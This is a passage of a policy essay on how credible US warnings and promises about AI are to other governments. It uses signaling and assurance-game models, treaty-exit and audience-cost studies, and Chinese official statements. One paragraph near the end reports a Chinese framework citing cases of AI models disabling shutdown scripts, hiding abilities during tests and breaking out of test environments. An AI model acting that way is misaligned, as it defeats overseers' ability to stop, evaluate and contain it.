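Warnings from a government that dislikes regulation can be more convincing than warnings from a neutral one. Suppose such a government warns with probability 0.5 when the danger is serious, because it often prefers to keep quiet, and with probability 0.05 when it is not. In the 1,000 situations, it gives 150 true warnings and 35 false ones. Its warning should raise another government's belief that the danger is serious to 0.81, compared with 0.66 for a warning from the consistent government, even though it gives no warning of half the serious dangers.

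How much a warning should change belief depends on the ratio between the chance of a true warning and the chance of a false one. This ratio is 4.5 to 1 for the consistent government, 1.2 to 1 for the erratic one, and 10 to 1 for the reluctant one. When false warnings are rare, a small increase in them makes warnings much less credible. If the reluctant government's chance of a false warning rises from 0.05 to 0.10, belief after a warning drops from 0.81 to 0.68. If its chance of a true warning falls by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.45, belief drops only to 0.79.

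In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned banks about an American company's AI model. The warning should have carried extra weight because his administration had opposed most rules on AI. A history of deregulation can make an administration's alarm more believable, so simply counting its reversals can understate its credibility.

But the other government has to agree that the warning goes against the speaker's interest. A rival might suspect that Washington warns about superhuman AI to slow the rival down, and put the probability of a warning at 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't. A warning would then raise its belief in the danger only from 0.3 to 0.33. The same warning can therefore be strong evidence to one government and almost none to another. Quarrels inside the administration also weaken the effect, because a warning about a company that some officials want to punish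 is no longer clearly against their interest.

### The ministry's own evidence

Most ministries have some evidence of their own, such as cyberattacks on their networks or results from their own testers. Suppose a ministry starts with a 0.3 probability that the danger is serious, which is odds of 3 to 7, and has seen something five times more likely if the danger is serious than if it is not. The erratic warning multiplies the odds by 1.2 and the ministry's own evidence multiplies them by 5, giving odds of 18 to 7, or a probability of 0.72.

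Almost all of that increase comes from the ministry's own evidence, which by itself would have taken belief to 0.68.

| Government giving the warning | Chance of warning if danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after no warning | Belief after a warning | Belief after a warning and own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Erratic | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
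| Averse to regulation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Whether these differences change what the ministry does depends on how certain it needs to be before acting. Suppose precautions would prevent twice as much harm as they impose if the danger is real, so they are worth taking once the ministry puts the probability of danger above 0.5. Without evidence of its own, the ministry acts on the consistent government's warning but ignores the erratic one's. If it has its own evidence, it acts on a warning from either government. The credibility of American warnings therefore matters most for governments that cannot test models themselves, and for dangers such as loss of control about which even a well-equipped government has little direct evidence.

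A credible government's silence can still matter to a ministry that has its own evidence. The ministry's belief would be only 0.21 if the consistent government gave no warning, and it would not act, whereas the same silence from the erratic government would leave its belief at 0.63, which is high enough for it to act.

The multiplication is valid only if the ministry's evidence is independent of Washington's. If both rest on the same report by an American company, the ministry counts one piece of evidence twice. This is a real risk with unreleased frontier models.

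A ministry can also compare what different informants say. Wolitzky describes conditions under which a listener can get the whole truth from two biased experts by responding to any disagreement in a way that both would dislike. These conditions are demanding, and Wolitzky doesn't present them as realistic. Verifiable evidence is a more practical remedy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A published test that foreign experts can repeat is close to disclosure, and its result doesn't depend on the president's current position.

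### Acts that cost something

When a government's words are not enough to convince others, it can give up something it values. Suppose a government that truly fears a danger would give up as much as 10 units of something it values to get others to act on it, while one that is only posturing would give up at most 3. If a government gives up 6, others can tell that its fear is real, because one that was posturing would not give up that much.

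*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two classic ways for leaders to make a signal costly, which it calls sinking costs and tying hands. Leaders sink costs by taking an action that is expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, typically by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish them for breaking. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also raises the risk of war.

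In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon admitted does not fit every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers one explanation. Mobilization sinks costs and also ties hands by improving a country's chances in a war. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. An observer should therefore treat even an expensive act as strong evidence rather than proof.

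*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two kinds of cost to sunk and tied-hands costs. Installment costs come due over time whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory. A government pays reducible costs up front and can recover them by keeping its word, like a deposit. In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made signals more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If officials react the same way, a token gesture on AI safety would be about as credible as a speech.

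A later reversal affects these signals differently. A sunk cost is already spent, so it still reveals as much as it did before about the government's intentions at the time. Installments stop when the policy does. Tied hands are the most vulnerable because they depend on someone punishing a leader who backs down. If a president reverses himself several times without visible punishment, other governments learn that backing down has few consequences for him, and they will see his next public vow as less binding. This is probably the most direct way for reversals on AI to damage the credibility of later American promises.

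The June controls on Anthropic's models look like an installment cost, since the United States gave up sales and influence for as long as they lasted. But Anthropic bore most of the loss, and an administration at odds with the company might have been willing to impose that loss without any real fear of the models. Observers should also judge the signal by the losses officials expected when they acted, which may have been greater than those incurred in the 18 days the controls lasted.

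### When a promise is worth relying on

The simplest model of a promise between rivals is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other does.

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their most advanced AI work or to race. These illustrative payoffs are the same for both.

| A government's payoff | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
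| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, and restraining alone is the worst. If a government thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3.

Because of that threshold, two governments that both want restraint can end up racing. Each needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. If either is less sure than that, it races, and the other is then better off racing too. A rival whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after a reversal will still hold back, but it will race if a further reversal lowers its confidence to 0.6. Other governments' conduct can therefore look unaffected by a series of American reversals and then shift suddenly.

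An ally deciding how far to depend on American AI faces a similar choice, except that its alternative is to hedge rather than race. If depending on American AI is worth 4 when Washington is reliable and 0 when it cuts the ally off, and hedging is worth 3 when Washington is reliable and 2 when it isn't, the ally also needs to be two-thirds sure of Washington before relying on it alone. An ally with a cheaper backup would need to be more certain.

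If the table's payoff for racing against a restrained rival were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. A government would then race even if it were certain that the other would keep its promise, so American credibility would not affect its choice.

Tying hands can turn this second game back into the first. A penalty of 2 for racing after the other side has kept its word cuts the payoff from 5 to 3. A sunk cost of 2 lowers every payoff equally, so racing remains as attractive relative to keeping one's word as it was before. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between commitment, which changes what a government will want to do, and signaling, which only reveals what it already wants.

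### Is the AI race an assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because winning would be worse for a government than mutual restraint. They argue that a government would have a reason to race only if the winner gained a decisive military advantage. But in that case, they argue, the loser might attack before the winner finished, the winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever ran that system could overpower democracy at home.

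The argument is strongest against people who favor a race for that military advantage. It is weaker against a government that expects large but ordinary gains from AI, or that doubts it could lose control of AI. Such a government might see its payoffs as closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each view is right. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, then estimates how bad a state must think the catastrophe would be before it prefers to pause. That threshold also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, and how certain both states are that superintelligence is possible.

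Their model has four possible outcomes. If states think losing control of AI would be much less bad than losing the race, both race, and promises are useless. If they think losing control would be disastrous enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between these extremes, each would pause if the other did, which is the assurance game. In the fourth outcome, the frontrunner pauses out of caution, while the country behind it races because it sees a chance to catch up.

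A rival that comes to believe American warnings will see losing control as more harmful, which can move it from the first outcome toward the assurance game, where American promises start to matter. A reversal that dismisses the danger gives the rival less reason to want restraint at all, while one that breaks a promise gives it less reason to expect restraint from Washington.

### How long the promise has to last

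A rival that gives up a lead today may be exposed for years, so it needs to know whether the American promise will last that long. Suppose the promise has a 90% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving three years is 72.9%. Its chance of surviving four is 65.6%, just under the two-thirds the rival needs, so it would be too weak to support a four-year plan even though it will very probably survive this year.

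Small differences in the yearly risk of reversal have large effects. If a promise has a 0.8 chance of surviving each year, the chance that it still holds falls below two-thirds after two years. With a yearly chance of 0.98, which might suit a statute better than an executive order, it stays above two-thirds for about 20 years. When Washington reverses one policy, other governments may lower their yearly estimate for all its similar promises, including those it has kept so far.

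The calculation is too simple because it treats the risk of reversal as the same every year. A president's own order may be fairly safe until the next inauguration and then very unsafe. If a promise survives a change of president, as the testing center's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did, a foreign government has reason to raise its estimate.

A government may also break its promise because its intentions change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem. Most signaling models assume that each government has a fixed set of intentions, or "type", which a costly act can reveal. But officials leave, and those who stay change their minds. Even if an act proves that a government is sincere today, it doesn't show what that government will want in three years, when its AI may be much more powerful.

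Patell and Guest apply this to a rival that fears the United States will use advanced AI to threaten its survival, and that could start a war to prevent it. The rival will hold back only if the chance that American intentions turn aggressive, multiplied by the harm that would follow, is no greater than the harm the war would do. If American aggression would be five times as bad for the rival as the war, it can tolerate a risk of at most one in five. A well-meant American promise is not enough if Washington's record suggests a higher risk.

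Sunk costs work badly here because an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rival calm, so it has even more reason to incur them. Penalties for breaking the promise work better, but they would have to outweigh the gains from dominating the world. Patell and Guest think the problem is easier in practice because a rival may doubt that such dominance is possible, and may need reassurance only until it catches up. They also suggest that regular diplomacy helps, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about intentions that may have changed.

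### Building trust in small steps

Rivals who start with little trust can try to build it through smaller agreements. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that this can work if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a fuller version of this argument, which Kydd published in 2005.

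In that version, each government is either benign or hostile, and trust is the probability that the other is benign. A benign government gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation. For a hostile government, those two payoffs are reversed. Either kind loses 1 by cooperating alone and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The two governments play twice, with different stakes in the first round.

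If the first-round stakes are too small, a hostile government will cooperate in order to cheat later, when more is at stake, so its good behavior proves little. If they are too large, even a benign government won't risk cooperating. In between, only benign governments cooperate, so cooperation in the first round shows each that it can trust the other in the second. Kydd claimed that this middle range always exists, however low trust is at the start, although lower trust calls for a smaller first step.

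Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small amounts of money. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in the first round at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperation at higher stakes was a better sign of good intentions, in line with Kydd's prediction. Cooperation in the second round was most common after a first round with middling stakes.

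But the players were much harder to reassure than the perfectly rational players in the model. When trust began at one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even when the stakes were moderate. If officials behave at all like these players, lost trust is harder to rebuild than Kydd's theory implies. A government that has lost a rival's trust through reversals can't rely on finding a first step of exactly the right size to regain it.

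### Where the assumptions may fail

The models assume that each side sees what the other does, but often it does not. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three problems that can each cause conflict: doubt about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, a faulty view of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. Misperceived actions are a serious problem in AI, because a company can train a model in secret and an outsider may mistake an American company's decision for Washington's.

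In an assurance game, uncertainty about the other side's beliefs can prevent cooperation even when both governments sincerely want it. Beijing might be 90% sure that Washington wants mutual restraint and still race, if it thinks Washington is only half sure that Beijing wants restraint and will therefore race too. An American reversal can start this process even if nobody in Beijing thinks American aims have changed, as long as Chinese officials suspect that Washington now expects them to be suspicious.

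In the numerical examples, each government also has a single view. But the Treasury, the Pentagon and the president have given different signals at the same time, and a foreign ministry could reasonably assign each a different pair of probabilities. A single score for "American credibility" would hide those differences. The ministry might, for example, trust a technical finding from the testing center, discount a presidential post, and treat a threat of export controls as credible because the Commerce Department has already carried one out.

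The examples also assume that other governments apply what they learn from one case to the next. The more closely a government thinks the cases are related, the more a broken promise on AI should lower its trust in other American promises. Bayes' rule does not determine how closely they are related, so the government has to look at how earlier American reversals turned out.

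## Have earlier American reversals cost the United States its credibility?

Earlier American reversals have probably reduced US credibility somewhat, mostly with the governments they directly affected and mostly when the United States seeks a new agreement. The evidence comes from treaty records, military disputes, survey experiments, and the cases of the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. Nearly all of it concerns promises and threats, so it is weaker evidence of whether other governments will believe an American warning.

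### Treaty partners and bystanders

The broadest evidence is in *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023), which studies what governments do after another country leaves a treaty they share. United Nations records from 1945 to 2010 cover 2,579 multilateral treaties and 572 cases in which one country left while others stayed. Because one exit makes others more likely, Schmidt studied only the 222 initial exits.

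The method compares the treaty's remaining members with countries that never belonged to it. If, after an exit, non-members joined 10% more agreements with the departing country than before and remaining members only 2% more, the method would attribute the difference to the exit, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

In the real data, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with a country in the seven years after it left a treaty. A government that would otherwise have joined 25 agreements with that country would have joined about 23. Non-members did not change their behavior significantly. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention. It spread to agreements on other subjects only when the country had left a security or economic treaty.

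Treaty exits are public, so if governments were only updating their opinion of a country's reliability, non-members should have reacted too. Schmidt argues that members react because they experience the broken commitment themselves. They lose the treaty's benefits and often have to defend the treaty in public. Schmidt also found that changes in the departing country's own behavior did not account for the drop in cooperation. This weakens the objection that countries leave treaties when their interests change, and that cooperation would therefore have declined anyway.

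Research on alliances also suggests that broken promises matter, though not always. In War on the Rocks, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cite findings that countries that honor their alliances are more sought after as partners and get better terms. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a past violation is a useful sign of unreliability only when it helps others tell reliable allies from unreliable ones.

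Schmidt's figure is an average for all countries, and the data end before Trump's first term. Other governments may find it harder to avoid agreements with the United States than with a smaller country, so the American penalty could be lower than 7.9%. It could also be higher, since American exits get more attention.

### The Paris climate agreement

The United States has left the Paris agreement twice. Under the agreement, nearly every country sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gas emissions. Trump announced the first exit in 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in early 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025.

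Other members were angry about the first exit, but none followed the United States out at the time. Gebru Jember Endalew, who chaired the group of least developed countries, called the exit a "betrayal", and other members publicly reaffirmed their commitments, according to Schmidt.

Other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States withdrew, but this is weak evidence that they still trusted Washington. Each country chose its own target, so staying required little faith in American promises. Cheaper wind and solar power also gave governments their own reasons to cut emissions. And they had little way to punish the United States, because nobody can exclude one country from the benefits of a more stable climate. The American return in 2021 is similarly weak evidence of restored trust, since a country can rejoin without the other members' approval.

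In a study of 532 international organizations since 1909, von Borzyskowski and a coauthor found that withdrawals generally did not end them. When an economically powerful country left, the organization even seemed more likely to survive, often because it reformed or the country came back. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) looks to alternative leaders and the institutions' own authority to explain why some institutions withstand an American exit while others decay. So an institution can do well after an American exit because its members have learned to manage without the United States.

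The damage may also appear in other treaties. In a separate study, Schmidt argues that a country's exit from a treaty pushes the remaining members to reform it, but also worsens their relations with that country, which slows reform of other treaties. Someone who looked only at the Paris agreement would miss the second effect.

The most reasonable lesson other governments could draw from the Paris Agreement is that American climate policy depends on which party holds the White House. They might believe a Democratic president's climate promise but expect it to end with the presidency. They could conclude this without thinking that American promises are worthless or that any individual president is dishonest.

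### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran deal is a harder test, because Iran had limited its nuclear program in return for an American promise of relief from sanctions. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

Reactions to the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal divided much as Schmidt's theory predicts. The other parties expressed disappointment and confirmed their commitment to the deal, and Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. Countries outside the deal reacted more mildly. Japan worried about the consequences but didn't criticize the United States. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but said Trump had "foreshadowed that, for a long time".

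Iran kept to the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in 2019. When Biden's officials tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed. Iran's demand for proof, after it had earlier accepted an assurance, is what we would expect if the United States had lost credibility.

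But the exit also took away the sanctions relief Iran had bargained for, which gave it a reason to stop complying whatever it thought of American promises. By 2022 Iran had a larger nuclear program to give up and a more hardline president. It had also distrusted the United States for decades. A demand for guarantees can also be a bargaining tactic. The reversal probably made a new agreement harder to reach, but this one case can't show how much of the failure it caused.

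After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments wanted trade with Iran to continue, but many large European companies left the country because they feared American sanctions. The withdrawal made American promises less credible without weakening American threats. A government can therefore doubt that Washington will keep an AI agreement and still expect it to enforce an export control.

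### Do governments judge each other by past conduct?

Some political scientists doubt that a country's record matters much in a crisis. Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to circumstances rather than character, so they don't assume it will back down again and it gains no reputation for weakness. Daryl Press studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 2005 Press reported no evidence that either group had based its predictions on whether the other side had backed down before. Both scholars concluded that leaders look mainly at an opponent's present power and interests.

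In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) used data on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars, and reached a different conclusion. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and reduced the weight of that episode to zero over ten years. They then tested whether other countries were more likely to start a new dispute with that country, allowing for military strength, distance, alliances and its number of past disputes, among other factors.

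A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in the past decade. Countries that had only watched it yield were about 60% more likely to challenge it. A country with no military victory in ten years was 50% more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before.

Reputation depended heavily on the subject of the dispute. Countries that had backed down over territory were more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller, statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader made no detectable difference, so a new president might inherit the old one's reputation.

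The two sides disagree partly because they looked at different moments. Press searched for references to past conduct in what leaders said during crises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that by then leaders have already used the other side's record to estimate how much it cares about the issue, and are concentrating on new information, such as troop movements. A leader who says "they don't care enough to fight" may be relying on the past without mentioning it. Comparing reputation with interests is then misleading, because leaders judge interests partly by reputation.

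Their main example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain would not fight, because it had tended to negotiate over former imperial territories since the Suez crisis of 1956. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials repeated that Britain didn't value the islands enough to go to war. A historian who read only the records from those weeks would find a judgment about British interests, but not that it had come from Britain's past behavior.

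This is a good answer to Press, but it doesn't support the Cold War belief that every retreat weakens a country everywhere. A critic replying to the pair in War on the Rocks accepted that America's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two positions are closer than the titles of the books and articles suggest. The pair's statistics are also correlations, and a country that yields may have weaknesses that its rivals can see but the data do not record.

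These studies all concern resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, and a rival can infer almost nothing about that from the repeal of an AI safety rule. Even within security policy, Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, found no robust evidence that American polarization emboldens adversaries. Among other tests, they checked whether foreign rivals became more hostile after rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

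### Do voters punish a president who backs down?

How well a promise constrains a president depends on how much support he would lose at home by breaking it. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. Governments rarely make threats they expect to regret, so there are few clear historical cases, and researchers have used experiments instead.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of such costs by putting experiments into public opinion surveys. Some Americans read about a president who threatened to defend a country from invasion and then did nothing, while others read about one who stayed out from the start. The empty threat reduced approval by 16 percentage points. Of those who explained their disapproval, 72% objected to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure was 61% after excluding those who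 thought the president had simply been incompetent.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, extended the design to presidents who promise to stay out of a war and then join it. They surveyed 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. Some read only that the president had changed course. Others also read that the president had received new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with the change.

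| What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, citing new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and did | 51% | Not tested |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% | Not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

Presidents who gave no explanation lost 22 points of approval for abandoning a threat and 12 for abandoning a promise to stay out. Presidents who cited new information avoided both penalties, and those who cited it when abandoning a threat were more popular than presidents who had never made one. Levy and colleagues took this idea from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, whose 2012 experiment produced a similar but weaker result. In that experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down citing new information and 33% approved of one who had always stayed out, but the difference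 was too small to be statistically reliable.

Later work suggests that audience costs are a weak restraint. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a replication of the 2015 experiment, found no penalty for entering a war after promising to stay out. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that the public punished broken threats regardless of party, but that both Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him. The public's reaction also depends on the issue. Casler and Clark's *Trade Rage* found that Americans generally support a president who backs down from a threat to raise tariffs, apparently because they don't want to pay for the tariffs.

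Scholars also disagree about whether the drop in support in these experiments shows that voters care about their country's reputation. People who read that a president backed down may disapprove because they conclude that the president is bad at the job. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that this biases the usual experimental design by an unknown amount.

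An audience cost can make a promise credible only if foreigners notice it. The historical evidence that they do is discouraging, since Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, does not seem to have taken American domestic politics seriously during the Cuban missile crisis. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment from October 2025, in which 1,404 Americans were asked to imagine a foreign leader threatening a US military base. Respondents expected a leader who made an empty threat to be 28.6 points less popular at home than one who made no threat. They expected about the same loss for a dictator as for an elected leader, so democracies had no advantage in making their threats believed.

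These results suggest that other governments shouldn't count on American voters to hold a president to a promise on AI safety. He can give a reason for changing his mind, and many voters will accept it. But respondents in the experiments read as fact that new information existed, which made the president's reason easier to accept than it would be in real life. Foreign officials don't have to accept his explanation, and they will want to see the information behind it. The Commerce Department published no such information when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

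### What foreigners think of American promises

*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022) reports an online survey of about 2,000 adults in Britain, a US ally, conducted in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree on policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a third read neither. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

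Reading about policy disagreement made British respondents 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable future partner, and 5 points less likely to agree that it tends to do what is right in world politics. It did not significantly change their views of existing commitments, such as whether the United States would come to Britain's aid. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any answer. The respondents seemed to mind American politicians' quarrels less than the prospect of the next government reversing the last one's policy.

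These effects are small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but Myrick only showed people a few sentences about a country they already had opinions on, many of them unfavorable. Even in the group that read nothing, most people thought the United States no longer kept its commitments to foreign countries, though they still expected it to defend Britain.

Officials negotiate agreements, so it matters whether they share the public's views. In an earlier account of the project, Myrick reported the same general pattern in a second experiment on 150 members of the British Parliament, who were more concerned about the long term than about immediate security. This result is less well documented, because the 2022 article covers only the public and leaves officials to future research. Dodge (2024), in *U.S. Domestic Polarization and Allied Assurance*, called the lack of research on allies' views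 a "glaring gap" and set out to ask policymakers and experts.

Ordinary opinion polls cannot fill this gap. British views of the United States grew less favorable in the years before 2020, but as Myrick notes, such a decline can reflect racial divisions, inequality or dislike of a particular president as easily as doubts about American reliability. Any poll taken during Trump's second term has the same problem. People who tell pollsters they distrust the United States may be objecting to its tariffs, and might have said the same even if its AI policy had never changed.

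In Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe a survey experiment in Argentina during Trump's second term. Some participants read about the American exit from the Paris agreement, while others read only background information. News of the exit did not meaningfully change Argentines' support for the agreement or for international law, but it slightly weakened their climate attitudes.

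### From treaties and threats to AI

The small shift in Argentina is the only result here that is relevant to warnings about danger. When the United States left the Paris agreement, some Argentines seem to have become a little less worried about climate change. Trump's description of the existential threat from AI as a "hoax" could have a similar effect abroad, and perhaps a bigger one. Foreign publics can consult decades of published science on climate change, but they have much less independent evidence about losing control of AI, so they may give more weight to what Washington does. This is a guess based on one survey of the general public, and officials with their own testers should be harder to sway.

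Takei and colleagues cite earlier work by Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. If that is true of AI, an American reversal would do less harm with a government that already distrusts Washington, but an American warning would also be less effective. Takei and colleagues also cite an experiment on resolve in which members of Israel's parliament answered much as the American public did, so the surveys have some relevance to officials.

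The findings on promises apply better to AI, but unlike in the treaty cases, the United States has not left an AI treaty, because it never joined one with binding limits on frontier models. When Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, he removed a requirement on American companies, and no foreign government had given anything up in return for it. Schmidt's results suggest that governments that only read about the change would have reacted little.

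Schmidt's theory points instead to governments that lost something themselves. Allied organizations lost access to Anthropic's models without warning in June, and Britain's testers spent 17 days in the fall unsure whether they would see new American models before release. Both disruptions were brief, and neither broke a treaty. But if American conduct on AI has reduced trust in Washington, the loss is more likely to show among British officials than among officials in a country that had no such access to lose.

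Damage of this kind may be hard to see, because an agreement that nobody proposes leaves no record. Reading about policy disagreement made Myrick's respondents warier of new agreements with the United States but did not significantly change their opinion of its existing commitments. If officials react similarly, they will keep their current arrangements with Washington but will take longer to sign new ones or will ask for more in return.

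Trump's shifts on AI also differ from the climate reversals in their timing. A government that expects American climate policy to change with the party in power can at least plan around elections. On AI, the same president moved from testing to ridicule to a voluntary accord within four months, with no election in between. Foreign officials would have to follow the arguments inside one administration to predict the next change, and they may decide it is easier to ask for commitments they can check.

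## Does Beijing believe American warnings about AI?

Chinese officials have publicly accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, and even that people could lose control of it. They are much less willing to trust the Americans who warn about these risks. They usually complain that the United States wants to hold China back. There is very little public evidence that Washington's policy shifts caused their distrust.

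Public statements are an imperfect guide to what these officials think. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". State media show the position the government wants to present, which may differ from what an individual official believes.

### Do Chinese officials think the danger is real?

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, collected such statements to show that China would cooperate, so its selection is one-sided.

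More detailed evidence came on September 14, when TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The framework says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology outruns human foresight and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles.

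The committee gave examples that it attributed to industry reports. Some models had refused to stop when users told them to, and had altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others had noticed they were being tested and hidden their abilities or actions. Some had used flaws in a test environment to break out and enter real computer systems. The committee didn't name any companies, but the last example closely matches what Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that summer. If those disclosures were its source, Chinese regulators found American companies' evidence believable enough to put in national guidance.

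The committee also acknowledged that users can remove or get around the safeguards of open models, which Chinese companies favor, and that developers cannot repair every copy. It complained that the safeguards of closed models, the kind most American frontier developers sell, are hard for outsiders to audit.

The framework is guidance rather than law, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained on state television that regulators could still use it as a standard for judging companies (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). The committee also made promoting AI innovation its first priority, so it was not proposing a slowdown.

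Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In an essay published the day before the framework, he listed six risks from AI, and loss of control was not among them. The list appears in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The first risk was hostile forces using fake recordings and automated accounts to attack China's political system. The others were hacking, espionage, foreign control of technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare.

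On hacking, Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade". Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used them against China. Chen seems to have accepted the American account of what these models can do, though his ministry may have had its own evidence.

But believing that warning does not necessarily make a government more cautious. A security minister who thinks an American model could break into Chinese infrastructure has a reason to want equally good Chinese models. Chen called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*) and wanted China to rely on itself.

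In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest statement on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

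These sources differ in how much they reveal about Beijing's views. The standards committee published its framework in both Chinese and English, so it was partly addressing foreigners. A skeptic could therefore dismiss its concern as diplomacy. The concern in *Qiushi* is harder to dismiss that way because it is written for the party. Chen was also writing mainly for Chinese officials, but he left loss of control off his list.

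Chinese officials may accept that the risk is real but not consider it urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank took that position in a report described in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon.

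### Control and speed

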